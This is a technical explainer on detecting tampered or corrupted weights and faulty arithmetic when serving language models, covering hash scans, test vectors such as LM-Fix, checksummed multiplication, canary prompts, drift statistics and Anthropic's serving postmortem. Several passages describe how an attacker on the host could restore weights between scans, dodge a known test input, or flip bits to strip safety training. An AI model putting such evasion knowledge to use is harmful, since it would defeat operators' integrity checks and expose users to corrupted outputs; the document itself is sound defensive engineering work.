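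Repeated random sampling is an inefficient way to find a single altered block. After 100 independent passes, the scan has made as many reads as the model has blocks, but it has read some blocks more than once and missed others, so the chance of detection is only 63%. Reaching 99% takes 459 passes. If the operator works through the blocks in a fixed order, 100 at a time, the scan is certain to reach the altered block within 100 passes.

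Random sampling is much better at detecting widespread changes. If an attacker flips 50 bits in 50 different blocks, each pass has about a 40% chance of finding at least one changed block. Liu and Tsai note that the number of blocks that must be sampled for a given chance of detection is proportional to N/m, where N is the total number of blocks and m is the number changed.

A fixed order is best for random faults, but an attacker who knows the order can alter a block just after the scan has read it. The shared service could secretly shuffle the order at the start of each rotation. The scan would still read every block, but the longest wait would nearly double to 199 passes, because a block may come first in one rotation and last in the next.

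### Changes that an attacker undoes before the next check

A periodic scan can miss a weight that an attacker alters and restores between two checks, even if the checks run at random times. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

Guo and colleagues dismiss the risk that a Rowhammer attacker will restore the weights before the next scan, since a cell that flips in only one direction can't flip back. An attacker who controls the host can simply write the original values back. If a scan reads each block once every T seconds and the attacker doesn't know when, the chance of catching a change to one block that lasts d seconds is d/T, for d less than T. A scan that reads each block every half second would catch a 50-millisecond change about one time in ten. In that time, a model that needs at least 5 milliseconds to read its weights for each token could generate up to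 ten tokens for each user.

Faster scanning narrows the gap between checking the weights and using them but can't close it. Checking the weights just before each answer goes out, as ModelShield does, doesn't close it either, because an attacker on the host could restore the original weights before the check. That approach also suits language models poorly, since many services show users each token as soon as the model produces it. To close the gap, the hardware has to check the same data it is about to use. RADAR does this in principle by checking weights as they arrive from memory.

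*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger version of this comparison for accelerators that run language models with low-precision weights. The method stores a keyed check inside the weights, which avoids most of the extra memory traffic that separate codes would cause. For 4-bit weights, it stores a 36-bit check in the lowest bits of 512 weights.

Changing those bits would normally invalidate the check, because they are part of the data it protects. SILK avoids this by computing each group's check from the higher bits of that group and the lowest bits of the previous one. After every 32 groups, a separate 128-bit code covers all the bits. The accelerator can start computing after the shorter checks pass, but results stay on the chip until the 128-bit code matches.

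Changing the lowest bits makes the model less accurate. Always using the same bit positions in TinyLlama, a small language model, raised perplexity by 29.5%. Many combinations of bits can carry the same check, so SILK chooses the least harmful one, which reduced the rise to 0.45%. Adjusting later weights to compensate reduced it to 0.07%. The average rise stayed below 0.4% for each 4-bit model in the main tests.

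In a hardware simulation, SILK added 0.41% to the time needed to process all the weights of a model with 500 million parameters, compared with 1.95% for a design with separate codes. The simulated chip read four bytes per clock cycle, or 2.4 GB per second at the design's clock speed of 600 MHz. This is about 1,400 times slower than the data-centre accelerator in the example above. SILK would have to be built into the chip, so operators could not install it on existing GPUs. It also relies on the chip's own arithmetic, so it would not detect a faulty sum.

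### Cached attention data

A scan of the weights will not detect corruption in a replica's other stored data, including its key-value cache. Many requests to a service begin with the same text, such as the operator's instructions to the model. Serving software saves the attention data for that text in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. A bit flip in these data affects only requests that begin with the same text.

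Yamamoto and Matsuura measured how long an error in cached data lasts. They flipped one bit and sent 100 further requests, then repeated the test 240 times with two models. The corrupted data stayed in the cache throughout, and the error affected later requests as often as earlier ones. Between about a third and all of the answers changed, depending on which bit they flipped.

Cached data have no permanent reference because the software creates them while the service is running. Yamamoto and Matsuura compute a SHA-256 hash when a block of cached data is complete, then hash the block again each time a new request reuses it. If the hashes differ, the software discards the block and recomputes it. The check required about 100 lines of new code in vLLM. It caught all 120 bit flips in a test and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without injected faults.

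The check did not seem to slow the model, which generated 13.80 tokens per second with it and 13.69 without. The difference is measurement noise. But the test ran one request at a time on a workstation whose processor and GPU share memory. A typical server would have to copy the data from the GPU to the host to hash it. Each block covers 16 tokens and takes about 2.25 MiB in one of the models tested, so reusing a 10,000-token document would mean copying and hashing about 1.4 GiB. Hashing on the GPU would avoid the transfer.

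Data can still be corrupted in the short gap between the check and the GPU's read, and new blocks are unprotected until the software stores their hashes. A flip in either period can affect one batch of requests before the next check finds it. SILK instead protects cached data on the chip. For example, when 8-bit data use only the values from −127 to 127, SILK lets the unused code for −128 also mean zero. Each zero can then carry one check bit without changing any value.

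Yamamoto and Matsuura offered their code in April 2026 to vLLM's maintainers, who declined it because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments. Their reason is sound for Rowhammer, since nobody has shown that an attacker can corrupt a chosen block of shared cached data. It is a weaker reason not to check for accidental faults, although error-correcting memory already repairs most single-bit flips.

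Hashing the cache can't detect values that were already wrong when they were hashed. If a replica computes a cache block with corrupted weights, the hash will match the wrong values, and they can remain in use after the operator reloads the correct weights. An operator who finds a changed weight should therefore clear the cache as well.

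## Running known inputs and checking the arithmetic

An operator also has to check the chip's results, because hashing the weights can't reveal faulty arithmetic. One way is to run a test vector, which is a fixed input with a known correct output. Another is checksummed matrix multiplication, which checks the arithmetic on users' own requests by calculating the same sum in two ways and comparing the answers. Both methods can also reveal wrong weights, but they miss some small changes that a hash would catch.

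### How LM-Fix tests a model with one token

*LM-Fix*, which appeared in November 2025, uses a fixed text as its test vector.

1. On a clean model, run the text, generate one token, and record the last layer's values just before the software chooses that token.
2. In service, answer a user's prompt but hold the answer back.
3. Run the fixed text again and generate one token.
4. Compare the last layer's values with the recorded ones. They must match exactly.
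5. If they match, release the answer. If they don't, repair the model and answer the prompt again.

Comparing the values is much more sensitive than comparing the token, because a wrong weight can alter thousands of values without changing which token scores highest.

The researchers made 500,000 random single-bit flips in each of ten models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The results for Llama 3.1 8B in bf16 show the trade-off between coverage and time.

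| Tokens in the test | Flips detected | Slowdown | Time per test, in generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9% | 0.5% | 1 |
| 10 | 69.1% | 0.6% | 1 |
| 40 | 83.7% | 0.9% | 2 |
| 100 | 89.6% | 2.2% | 4 |
| 200 | 93.6% | 4.0% | 8 |
| 600 | 97.0% | 10.7% | 21 |
| 1,000 | 98.1% | 17.0% | 34 |

The slowdown assumes one test after every answer of about 200 tokens, so each 0.5% of slowdown equals the time needed to generate one token. The last column uses this conversion to show how long a test takes by itself. If a replica takes 20 milliseconds to generate a token, a 1,000-token test takes about 0.7 seconds. Running it once a minute would use about 1% of the replica's time.

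The paper recommends 200 tokens, but in places it overstates the coverage at that length. Its abstract reports coverage above 94%, which only five of the ten models reached. Another passage reports more than 98%, which only an 8-bit version of Phi 4 mini reached, with 99.8%. The lowest coverage was 91.1%, for Llama 2 13B.

The researchers' argument that less frequent tests would still be safe no longer holds. They reasoned that Rowhammer is slow, citing the roughly 30 hours per memory bank that GPUHammer needed for one useful flip, but GPUThor is far faster. Their argument also never applied to accidental faults or to an attacker who controls the host.

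### Why some flips leave the result unchanged

Rounding hides many small changes. A bf16 weight of 0.015625 grows to about 0.015747 if its lowest fraction bit flips. If the layer multiplies that weight by an input of 2, an output that should be 3 becomes about 3.00024. Between 2 and 4, bf16 can store only multiples of 0.015625, so the output rounds back to 3.

The flip changes the stored output only if the exact result was very close to a rounding boundary, which would happen for about one input in 64. Longer tests detect more flips because each token gives the weight a different input. With 200 tokens, there is about a 96% chance that at least one output changes. That change must then survive rounding in every later layer and affect the final token's values.

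In very short tests, some weights also have no effect on the output. Attention combines information from the tokens in shares that add up to one. With only one token, its share is always one, whatever the values of the weights that produce the queries and keys. Those weights make up about 8% of Llama 3.1 8B.

The coverage figures probably also leave out much of the embedding table, which has a separate row for each of 128,256 possible tokens and holds about 6.5% of the model's weights. A test of 1,000 tokens uses fewer than 1% of the rows, so it couldn't detect as many as 98.1% of flips if they were spread evenly over the whole model. The researchers must have made few or no flips in the table.

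Using 1,000 tokens instead of 200 cut the share of missed flips from 6.4% to 1.9%. If each block of 200 tokens had detected flips independently, almost none would have been missed, so the remaining flips are hard for any test vector of this kind to catch.

### Are the undetected flips harmless?

The researchers call the flips they missed "silent safe bit-flips" because most were in the least significant bits and perplexity barely changed. Calling them safe is reasonable for random faults in the main layers of a dense model. In bf16, one random flip in 16 (6.25%) hits the lowest fraction bit, which is close to the share that the 200-token test missed.

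That doesn't always hold, though. Perplexity is an average over ordinary text, so a flip that matters only for an unusual input would barely change it. The test vector has the same weakness. If a flip greatly enlarges a value in the embedding row for a rare token, neither check will detect it until that token appears.

*LM-Fix* detected every attack when tested against two published methods that remove a model's safety training with 5 to 25 bit flips. But neither method was designed to avoid detection. An attacker who knew the test input could search for flips that leave its result unchanged, so an operator should keep the input secret and replace it regularly.

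### Finding and repairing the damaged weight

When a test fails, *LM-Fix* clears the accelerator's cache and runs the test again, in case the error was in the cache and not in the stored weights. If the results still differ, it compares each layer's output with a recorded output to find the damaged layer.

A layer with four weights shows how it then finds the weight. Suppose the weights and the test input are

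W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and x = (5, 6).

The correct outputs are 1×5 + 2×6 = 17 and 3×5 + 4×6 = 39. If a fault changes the 4 to 20, the outputs become 17 and 135, so the damage is in the second row. Turning the matrix on its side and repeating the test shows that the damage is in the second column. The only weight in both is the 20. Its original value w must satisfy

3×5 + w×6 = 39,

so w = 4. Several damaged weights require several equations, and the researchers stored enough reference data to repair up to 50 weights in each layer. The method reads each weight's bits as a whole number for this calculation, so rounding can't affect the repaired value.

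The reference data take up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory, and the paper reports repairs more than 100 times as fast as a full reload. This speed is most useful for a device that must download its model over a slow connection. It matters less in a data centre, where even a very large model can load in under a minute. The method also can't fix a defective memory row or the thousands of wrong weights that a faulty loader might produce.

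### Adding a checksum to each matrix multiplication

Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced checksummed matrix multiplication in 1984 under the name algorithm-based fault tolerance. It relies on having two ways to calculate the sum of a layer's outputs.

With the weights and input above, the outputs add up to 17 + 39 = 56. The columns of W add up to (4, 6), and multiplying these sums by x gives 4×5 + 6×6 = 56. If the two totals differ, there has been an error.

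| Situation | Sum of the outputs | Column sums times x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 56 | 56 | Match |
| The 4 becomes 20; column sums stored from clean weights | 152 | 56 | Alarm |
| The 4 becomes 20; column sums recalculated from memory | 152 | 152 | Fault missed |
| Weights correct, but the chip calculates 39 as 47 | 64 | 56 | Alarm |

The third row shows why the column sums must come from clean weights. If the software recalculates them from the damaged matrix, they become (4, 22), and the same error appears on both sides.

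Some versions for language models can't detect a wrong weight. The one that Huang and colleagues describe adds up the inputs in a batch instead of the weights. Suppose a second request has the input (1, 1). The damaged matrix gives (17, 135) for the first request and (3, 23) for the second, which add up to (20, 158). Multiplying the combined input, (6, 7), by the same damaged matrix also gives (20, 158). The totals match because both include the wrong weight, so this version detects only faulty arithmetic.

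*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) explains how a second, weighted checksum can locate a single arithmetic error. The weighted checksum counts the first output once, the second twice, and so on. In the last row of the table, the ordinary checksum is too high by 8 and the weighted one by 16. Dividing 16 by 8 gives 2, so the error is in the second output, and subtracting 8 from that output restores the correct value of 39.

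### The tolerance that rounding forces

In integer arithmetic, the two totals match exactly unless there is a fault. In bf16, they usually differ slightly even on a healthy chip, because the two calculations round differently. The check therefore needs a tolerance, and any error smaller than the tolerance goes undetected.

The traditional tolerance is proportional to K × u, where K is the number of products in each sum and u measures the format's rounding error. The formula works only if K × u is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, K × u is about 0.0005 with 32-bit numbers but about 32 with bf16, so the formula does not work for bf16.

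In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) directly measured about 80 million rounding differences from healthy bf16 multiplications on a Tesla T4, an older NVIDIA GPU. Khosla then set the tolerance to allow one false alarm per million multiplications and flipped single bits in the outputs.

| Bit flipped in the output | Detected, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| One of the top four exponent bits | 166 |
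| One of the other four exponent bits | 138 |
| Sign | 156 |
| One of the top four fraction bits | 10 |
| One of the lowest three fraction bits | 0 |

Overall, the check caught 76% of exponent flips, well below the 90% target Khosla had set before collecting data. Some of the largest errors made the difference between the totals infinite or undefined, and an early version of the analysis counted these as missed because the comparison with the tolerance returned false. A monitor should test for infinite and undefined values separately.

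One false alarm per million multiplications is also too many for a large service. Each multiplication in the experiment had 4,096 rows, whereas a token in service adds one row to each multiplication. A model with about 225 weight matrices would have one false alarm every 18 million tokens. At 1,000 tokens a second, each replica would have one every five hours, and a service with 128 replicas would have one every two or three minutes. An operator could have a second accelerator repeat the flagged calculation and alert staff only if the results differ by more than rounding would explain.

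Gao and colleagues avoid most false alarms with a looser tolerance, which they estimate from the average, largest and smallest values in each row. They had no false alarms in 100,000 trials of each configuration. But in bf16 the tolerance was 48 to 158 times as large as the actual rounding difference. With large matrices, the check caught every flip in the top four exponent bits, but it caught only 0% to 68% of flips two bits further down, depending on the data.

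Checking the result before the chip rounds it to 16 bits allows a tolerance about 1,000 times smaller. This requires changing the GPU's multiplication routine, because it normally discards the more precise result.

Real faults may still be too small to catch. Khosla recounts that Ma and colleagues tried a checksum on their 15 defective machines and detected errors on only one, even with 32-bit numbers. In bf16, the checksum raised false alarms on healthy machines.

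### What the checks cost in language-model inference

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and one input, the check adds a few thousand operations to nearly 17 million. The slowdown is much larger than those counts suggest because the GPU also has to move extra data, and memory traffic already limits inference speed.

Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, timed a checksum and a simpler alternative. A correct output can't exceed the length of its row of weights times the length of the input, where length means the square root of the sum of squares, so the simpler method flags any output that does. In the four-weight example, the second row has length 5 and the input has length 7.81, so the limit is 39.05. The correct output is 39, but the damaged weight gives 135, which triggers an alarm. As with column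 sums, the row length has to come from clean weights.

The researchers flipped bits in the outputs of four dense models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The simpler method caught 99% as many faults as the checksum, and neither raised a false alarm on fault-free runs. Both methods missed some faults that changed the answer, so the simpler method caught less than 99% of all faults.

The checksum was clearly better for a mixture-of-experts router, where the simpler method had only 55% of its detection ability. A small error there can send a token to the wrong expert while every value stays within its limit.

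Huang and colleagues tried to reduce the overhead by protecting only some layers. They also tested generating the first token of each answer twice and comparing the two. Both runs use the same weights, so this check cannot detect a corrupted weight.

| Method | Cost | What it detected |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum with an adaptive tolerance (Gao and colleagues) | 12% on average, for matrix multiplication on an Ascend 910B accelerator | All flips in the top four exponent bits |
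| Checksum (Altenbernd and colleagues) | 6% to 13% of inference time, not counting the time to set the tolerance | Most large errors |
| Limit on output size (the same study) | Under 5%, and almost nothing for larger models | 99% as much as the checksum in dense models |
| Checksum on selected layers (Huang and colleagues) | Not timed; covers about 31% of the multiplication work | Faults behind 80% to 90% of the lost accuracy |
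| First token generated twice (the same study) | 3.4% longer wait for the first token | 82% of harmful faults in computing the first token |

Altenbernd et al. and Khosla tested arithmetic checks by injecting errors into outputs, not stored weights. Their detection rates therefore don't measure how well a check that uses column sums computed from the uncorrupted weights would find a corrupted weight.

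Attention also needs special treatment because fast GPU routines combine its multiplications with other steps. Altenbernd and colleagues left those multiplications unprotected. *FT-Transformer* (2025) and *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) propose checksums that fit inside such routines. *ReaLM* (2025) instead saves time by recomputing a result only if the error is likely to affect the model's answers.

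### NeuroPots, a trap for attackers

Before these methods were applied to language models, Liu, Yin and colleagues (*NeuroPots*, 2023) tried to make tampering with image classifiers easier to find. They noticed that a chosen-bit attack on ResNet-20 hit different layers when the attacker used different sample images. They could not reliably predict which layers to guard, so they planted a few attractive targets and guarded those.

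The attacker looks for weights with a large gradient, and a weight's gradient is proportional to the value it multiplies. If a neuron's output is 2 and the next weight is 0.5, their product is 1. Raising the output to 10 and lowering the weight to 0.1 leaves the product unchanged but makes the gradient five times as large, so the attacker is more likely to choose that weight. In ResNet-34, the planted weights made up about 0.5% of the total. Checking and repairing them took 0.69 milliseconds, while the model took 14 milliseconds to process an image.

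Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows where the planted neurons are can avoid them. *Crossfire* (2025) adds that choosing these neurons at random can miss important ones or include inactive ones. According to *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025), a training method that makes models less sensitive to bit flips could reduce the number of planted neurons by 60% to 80%, but the defence would still need checksums or secure memory.

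NeuroPots is now mainly of historical interest. It saves time by checking very few weights, so it would miss nearly all random faults. A data-centre GPU can hash every weight with little overhead.

### Getting the same result from a healthy model

An exact comparison works only if a healthy model produces the same values each time. As in training, rounding makes this difficult because it can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose the chip rounds each result to bf16, which can store 256 and 258 but not 257. Then (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

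During inference, the order of arithmetic operations often depends on how many requests the GPU processes together (the batch size). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that common GPU routines can give identical results for a fixed batch size but different results when it changes. A user's request can therefore produce different values depending on how busy the service is.

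Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that avoid this problem. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts that a model using them gave identical results in 1,000 runs. In the company's separate speed test with Qwen3-8B, however, the new routines took about 62% longer than ordinary ones (42 seconds instead of 26). In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), a server processing 11 requests slowed from 931 to 415 tokens a second because one of them required repeatable results.

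An operator can avoid most of that overhead by running the test vector alone in its batch, with the same settings used to record the reference. The LM-Fix paper also suggests running the test alongside users' requests, but this would cause false alarms with ordinary routines.

A test that runs alone can miss faults, because the GPU may use a different routine for a single request than for a large batch, and some faulty chips fail only under heavy load. An operator could record a second reference with a full batch of fixed requests, so that the test resembles normal traffic but still gives repeatable results.

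References don't carry over between types of accelerator. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a study in which accuracy on a set of competition maths problems varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, although the model always chose the most likely token. The routines from Thinking Machines Lab don't remove differences between chip designs. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that even on the same hardware, two routines that each give repeatable results can disagree. The operator therefore needs a separate reference for each configuration and a new one after any software update that changes the calculations.

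### Experts that the test never reaches

A test vector can't detect damage in weights it doesn't use, which is a serious problem for mixture-of-experts models. All ten models in the LM-Fix experiments were dense, so the coverage figures don't apply to mixture-of-experts models.

Suppose each layer has 256 experts and sends each token to eight of them. If every expert were equally likely, the chance that n tokens would all miss a particular expert is

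(1 − 8/256)ⁿ.

If the router chose experts at random with equal probability, a test with 100 tokens would miss about 4% of them, or around 11 in each layer. With 200 tokens, it would miss one expert in every two layers or so. Real routers choose some experts much more often than others, so a test using ordinary text would probably miss more.

The problem is worse in the last layer because LM-Fix compares only the final token's values, and no later attention step can bring in information from the other tokens. Only the eight experts that process the final token there can affect the result, however long the test is. Comparing every token's values would fix this.

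An operator can also record which experts each test uses and add texts until the tests have used every expert, or send fixed inputs directly to each expert. Another reason to run tests of a mixture-of-experts model separately from user traffic is that some routers limit how many tokens an expert can accept, so other requests in the batch can change which experts the test uses, as *DiFR* (2025) explains.

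A checksum with clean column sums avoids the coverage problem because it checks an expert's weights whenever a request uses them. A damaged expert goes undetected until a request uses it, but it does no harm before then.

### How these checks compare with hashing

| Fault | Hash scan | Test vector | Checksummed multiplication, with clean column sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large change to a weight | Detects | Detects if the test uses the weight | Usually detects when a request uses the weight |
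| Very small change to a weight | Detects | May miss | Misses |
| Change that an attacker soon reverses | Detects only if the scan reads the weight in time | Detects only if the test runs in time | Can detect while a request uses the weight |
| Faulty arithmetic | Misses, unless the fault spoils the hash itself | Detects if the fault occurs during the test | Detects large errors in the operations it covers |

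Hashing is the better check for stored weights. Test vectors are most useful for finding faulty chips, and they are much easier to install than checksums, which require new GPU routines.

The private cluster's deadline for detecting faulty arithmetic is one day. Taking replicas out of service for hour-long diagnostics would use nearly 5% of its capacity, while a 1,000-token test every minute would use about 1%. How well the test works depends on how often the fault appears. Lei and colleagues found a GPU that went wrong in one of 50 runs of a small training job. If a test vector triggered a fault that often, 228 tests would have a 99% chance of catching it and would take less than four hours.

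Some of the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined went wrong as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Running one known input a minute would take about 190 years on average to reveal a fault that rare. Checksums are more likely to catch it because they check every request, but they can only detect errors larger than the tolerance.

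## Watching live outputs for a loss of quality

An operator can also monitor the quality of a replica's answers. This is the only monitoring that measures what users care about, and it can reveal faults in the serving software that leave every weight correct. It provides weaker evidence about the weights themselves, because quality can fall for other reasons and many weight changes do not lower it.

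| Signal | What it can reveal about the weights | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Canary prompts scored on each replica | Changes that make the model worse at the tasks in the prompts | Harmless changes, and damage to abilities that no prompt tests |
| Token probabilities on fixed prompts | Some changes too small to alter an answer | Changes to weights that the prompts don't use |
| Rate of malformed or repetitive text | Damage severe enough to break the text | Answers that are fluent but wrong |
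| Disagreement between replicas | A replica that behaves differently from the others | Errors that every replica shares |
| User complaints | Harm that nobody thought to test for | Small losses of accuracy |

None of these signals can prove that a weight has changed, since a faulty chip or a wrong software setting can have the same effect. After an alarm, the operator should hash the replica's weights, which takes seconds.

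### One bad replica among 200

Canary prompts need to be questions whose answers software can mark, such as maths problems with a single correct number or programming tasks with tests. The operator has to send them to each replica directly, because a load balancer shares requests among the replicas, and a corrupt replica in a fleet of 200 would receive only about one prompt in 200.

Suppose each replica normally answers 80% of canary prompts correctly, and one of the 200 falls to 70%. The fleet's average falls by only 10 ÷ 200 = 0.05 percentage points. The number of graded answers that an operator needs to detect a fall is roughly

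n = (z₁ + z₂)² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the normal share of correct answers and d is the size of the fall. The value z₁ depends on the false-alarm rate and is 1.645 for a 5% rate in a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall. The value z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detection.

| What the operator tests | Fall to detect | Graded answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| The bad replica alone | 10 points | About 100 |
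| The fleet average | 0.05 points | About 4 million |

The drop in quality is 200 times smaller in the fleet average. The number of answers needed to detect it grows with the square of that ratio, so the fleet average requires 40,000 times as many. The operator doesn't know in advance which replica is bad, but testing all 200 separately takes only about 20,000 answers in total.

Separate tests produce many more false alarms. If the operator tests 200 healthy replicas every hour at the 5% level, an average of ten will fail each hour by chance, or about 7,300 a month.

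A stricter test can remove nearly all the false alarms with four times as many prompts. For false alarms to average one a month, each test can have only about a 1 in 146,000 chance of raising one, which increases z₁ to about 4.35 and the number of prompts to about 430. On a replica that answers one request a second, running the test every hour would use 12% of capacity, but running it once a day would use only 0.5%.

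### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative-sum chart avoids the choice between a large test and a weak one. It combines the results of many small tests, so a slight but persistent fall eventually triggers an alarm. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page and gives the usual formula:

Uᵢ = max(0, Uᵢ₋₁ + Xᵢ − μ − K).

Here U is the running total, X is the latest measurement and μ is its normal average. K is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up, and operators often set it to half the change they want to detect. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of good results can't cancel out later bad ones.

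Suppose the operator sends a replica 20 canary prompts an hour and counts the wrong answers. A healthy replica averages four wrong answers, and one whose accuracy has fallen to 70% averages six, so μ is 4 and K is 1. Each hour, the chart adds the number of wrong answers minus five to its total. The replica becomes corrupt after the third hour, and the alarm threshold is 8.

| Hour | Wrong answers out of 20 | Change | Running total |
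|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | +2 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 8 | +3 | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | 7 | +2 | 8 (alarm) |

No single hour was alarming. Even in the worst one, the replica got eight answers wrong, and a healthy replica would get eight or more wrong about 3% of the time.

A threshold of 8 is too low for a large fleet because it would raise a false alarm on a healthy replica about every 18 days, or 11 a day across 200 replicas. Raising the threshold to 19 would reduce this to fewer than one a month. The chart would then take about 19 hours on average to detect a fall to 70%, but only about four hours for a fall to 50% and two for a replica that got everything wrong. The prompts would use about 0.6% of a replica's capacity.

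These figures hold only if every answer is new evidence. If the operator sends the same 20 prompts every hour with no randomness in the model's choice of tokens, a healthy replica will get almost the same ones wrong each time. So the operator should draw each batch from a large pool of prompts.

Repeating an ordinary statistical test as data arrive works much less well. Li (2026) tried this in *Who Drifted* on scores from a judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. A test at the 5% significance level, rerun after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

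Li's alternative treats monitoring as a series of bets that the scores have moved away from normal. An imaginary stake starts at 1 and grows when the bets succeed. If nothing has changed, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the operator looks. This method detected a change in the judge's version in all 60 runs, while a cumulative-sum chart that Li calibrated to limit false alarms detected it only 8% of the time. This is weak evidence against charts in general, because it is one comparison on a small shift and a chart's sensitivity depends heavily on its settings.

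### Comparing answers question by question

An operator can detect smaller drops in quality by comparing a replica with a clean reference model on the same questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts McNemar's test, from 1947, for this purpose. The test counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

For example, suppose the reference model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and the replica gets 780. This difference is not statistically significant in a test that treats the two totals as independent. But suppose the scores differ on 40 questions, and the replica does worse on 30 of them and better on 10. If the replica were as good as the reference, it would be equally likely to do better or worse on each of those questions, and a split at least this bad would occur only about once in 900 tests.

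To find the number of questions needed, replace p(1 − p) in the earlier formula with the share of questions on which the scores differ. Detecting a two-point fall takes about 2,500 answers with the original formula when p is 80%, but only about 620 with this one if the scores differ on 4% of questions.

A model's scores can vary between runs even if its weights are unchanged. When Kübler and colleagues at Amazon ran the same model twice with the same command, 1.3% of its scores changed. Changing the serving software, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%, although none of these changes made the model measurably worse.

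On about 25,000 questions, the test clearly detected a fall of 0.79 points caused by storing cached attention data and computing attention in an 8-bit format. Kübler and colleagues also claim to detect falls of 0.3 points. The 0.3-point result had a 2.5% chance of arising without a real fall. That may be enough for a single check before release, but it is far too weak for a service that runs thousands of tests a month.

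The comparison also exposed what looked like a software bug. A compressed version of a model with 70 billion parameters scored 18% in vLLM, while the original scored 57%. A spot check with other software showed a much smaller loss. Checking a hash of the stored weights might not have caught such a bug, because the weights themselves could have been intact.

Operators can save time by removing questions whose scores rarely change. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times with some randomness and found that 5,604 of 12,032 questions gave the same result every time. Leaving these out nearly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the questions on which two compressed versions differed from the original. This may work less well for finding corruption, because a wrong weight could make the model fail questions it used to always get right. Operators should therefore keep some easy questions.

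### Signals that need no correct answer

Canary prompts are a tiny part of the traffic, but software can check every answer for broken text. It can count invalid characters, repeated phrases, sudden changes of language and answers that stop too early. Suppose 0.1% of answers normally fail these tests and one corrupt replica fails on 5%. If that replica gives one answer a second, its failures would rise from about four an hour to 180, and the operator would know within minutes. The average failure rate across 200 replicas would rise only from 0.1% to about 0.12%, so the software also needs to count failures separately for each replica.

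The test does not detect fluent errors of the kind that Xu and colleagues produced by tampering. It can also raise false alarms if some replicas receive unusual requests, such as a batch of documents in another language.

A judge can grade live answers that have no single correct version, but its grading may change when its provider updates it. Li checks for this by having the judge regularly regrade a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Because the answers never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. With this check included, a system that used a cheap judge on every answer and a stronger one on a sample cost about 64% as much as using the stronger judge on everything.

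Li also found that averaging can hide a drop in quality on one topic, just as it hides one bad replica. A test of the overall scores never detected such a drop at any of three sampling rates, while separate tests for each topic did. A damaged expert in a mixture-of-experts model could produce this pattern. But splitting the results by both topic and replica would leave few answers in each group, so an operator would probably have to split by only one of them or wait longer for an alarm.

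Human graders are slower and more expensive than a model judge, but their labels can supplement the judge's. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combined a small number of human labels with a model's labels and shortened the average time to an alarm on a question-answering task.

Disagreement between replicas can reveal changes that don't lower the average score. If healthy replicas with the same hardware and software differ from the reference on about 1.3% of scored answers, one that differs on 4% stands out even if half of the changes are improvements. Kübler and colleagues argue against using such changes to judge quality, because in their tests compressing one model changed 8.7% of its scores without measurably reducing accuracy. But for an operator looking for corruption, any unexplained change is worth investigating.

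User complaints cover a far wider range of tasks than any test set, but they are noisy and usually arrive late. They are much more useful if the service records which replica produced each answer. If 40 complaints were spread by chance over 200 equally busy replicas, the chance of at least one replica getting five or more would be about 1 in 2,800, so five complaints about the same replica would be strong evidence of a local fault.

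### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) traced a weeks-long loss of quality in the company's Claude models to three faults in the software that served them. None of the faults corrupted the weights, but they show how lasting degradation can go unnoticed in a large service.

| Fault | How long it lasted | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error that sent some requests to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August to 4 September; the fix reached every platform by 18 September | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
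| Wrong setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips | 25 to 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1; until 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Occasional wrong tokens; Anthropic gave no share of requests |
| Compiler bug that could drop the most likely token | 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5; until 12 September for Opus 3 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5 and suspected for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4; no share given |

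The routing error became much worse on 29 August, when a routine change to the load balancer sent more short requests to the wrong servers. The worst hour was on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. On Amazon's cloud platform, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%.

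Some users fared much worse than average. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the next ones from the same user probably did too. Other users saw nothing wrong, which made the reports seem contradictory.

The wrong setting on the TPU servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English could get Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and code the model wrote could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic later added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

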